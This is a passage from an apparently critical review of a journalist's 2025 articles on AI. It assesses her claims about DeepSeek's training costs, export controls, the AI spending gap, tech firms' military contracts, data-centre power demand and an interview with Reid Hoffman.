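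The $5.6 million figure can't support so strong a conclusion. It covers the computing time for V3's final training run but not the earlier research and experiments, so nobody could have built a rival to OpenAI from scratch for that sum. Snow did report doubts about DeepSeek's account, including that Microsoft was investigating whether DeepSeek had access to OpenAI technology. If it had, OpenAI had in effect paid some of V3's development costs. Snow made one of her conclusions depend on whether "DeepSeek's claims hold up", but by the end of the article she dropped that condition and wrote that the moat "was never there".

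She also argued that the export controls had backfired, because a shortage of good chips had forced DeepSeek to innovate. Yet in the same paragraph she cited a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, still considered the shortage a bottleneck. The controls could have both made DeepSeek more efficient and held it back. To judge which effect was bigger, Snow would have needed some idea of what DeepSeek could have done with better chips.

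Snow's reporting on money was better supported. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, had described a $600 billion gap between what technology companies were spending on AI and what they were earning from it. Cheaper training could help close that gap. It could also make data centre projects look like a "costly overreaction", including Stargate, a plan announced at the White House the week before to invest up to $500 billion. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed, arguing that companies would still need the data centres to run AI for their users.

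Snow quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to show that DeepSeek's success might not be bad news for the technology giants. Nadella expected cheaper AI to increase demand, citing the Jevons paradox, in which people use a more efficient technology so much more that total consumption of a resource rises. Snow also wrote that there had always been reason to expect AI's "massive energy appetite" to come down, but if Nadella was right, efficiency might make it grow.

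Snow's last argument was for openness, because DeepSeek had made its model available for others to build on and she believed that AI's biggest advances had often come from researchers sharing their work. She cited François Chollet, a Google researcher who had argued that OpenAI set back artificial general intelligence by five to ten years when it stopped publishing its research. Snow assumed that faster progress is good, and she didn't consider the main safety objection, that a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it and that the company's promises don't bind those people. Her article about the safety watchdog came out less than two months later.

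### Technology companies and the Pentagon

Snow's June 2025 Quartz article about military contracts also mixes reporting with argument, and the reporting is solid. OpenAI had signed a $200 million defence contract, and Meta was working with Anduril, a defence start-up, on headsets that would show soldiers battlefield information. Executives including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir were joining the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels. They would skip basic training and serve about 120 hours a year as advisers. They would not work on projects involving their own employers, but Snow noted that they would have a say in military strategy while those employers competed for contracts.

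She contrasted this with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Almost 5,000 Google employees had signed petitions against the company's part in it, and dozens had resigned. Google let the contract lapse and adopted principles that restricted military work.

Snow attributed the reversal to the expense of AI, which she said consumers alone couldn't cover, and wrote that military work "may be essential for survival". This is plausible, but she cited no company's accounts to support it. OpenAI's $200 million is also tiny beside the $600 billion gap she had written about in February. Companies may want defence work for other reasons, such as political influence or a belief that the military ought to have good AI. She quoted only an Army general, speaking to The Wall Street Journal, and Anduril's chief executive, and neither addressed the companies' motives.

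The weakest and most memorable claim is that every ChatGPT query and Instagram scroll "now potentially trains military targeting algorithms". In her last sentence, Snow dropped "potentially" and wrote that Americans' daily interactions "train the AI systems that target enemies abroad". Her evidence shows that companies were adapting commercial models for military customers, but not that anyone was feeding users' chats or browsing into targeting systems, which is a separate and more alarming claim. NextDraft's newsletter *Revenge of the Nerds* quoted the passage containing the first version.

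A less dramatic but stronger reason for worry is that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office from 94 people to 45 in May 2025. Congress set up the office in the 1980s after weapons performed badly in combat. If companies loosen their own rules while the Pentagon loses about half its testers, fewer people are left to find out whether an AI system works before soldiers depend on it.

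### The AI boom, electricity and Reid Hoffman

Snow returned to AI spending in the Weekend Brief of 8 March 2025, "Is AI a bubble now?" The website's headline included the answer "It's complicated". Two days earlier she had written about the dot-com crash and asked what investors could learn from it 25 years later. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares had more than doubled in a year before it peaked on 10 March 2000.

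Over the next few months she wrote at least four articles about data centres. In April she covered a slowdown in building by Amazon and Microsoft, and in May she covered Microsoft's cancellation of planned data centres in Ohio. In June she wrote one article about the race to get more computing out of every watt, then another about a forecast from the consulting firm Deloitte that AI data centres could need 30 times more power by 2035. That would mean growth of roughly 40% a year for a decade. Forecasts that far ahead are little more than informed guesses, but this one fits Nadella's prediction better than Snow's hope that AI's demand for power would shrink.

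Snow's interview with LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman appeared on 27 January, when he had a new book to promote. In her summary, Hoffman wanted people to stop worrying and learn to love AI, "just not too much". He was hardly neutral, since he had invested in AI companies and cofounded one. The headline also mentioned his outreach to Donald Trump, who had returned to the White House a week earlier.

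### After July 2025

Snow's last known articles are two versions of a piece on Tesla's and Waymo's robotaxis, published by Quartz at the end of June 2025. She has no known articles from August 2025 to December 2026, and her current employer and title are unknown. She may well have kept writing, since bylines are easy to lose track of when a freelancer changes outlets.
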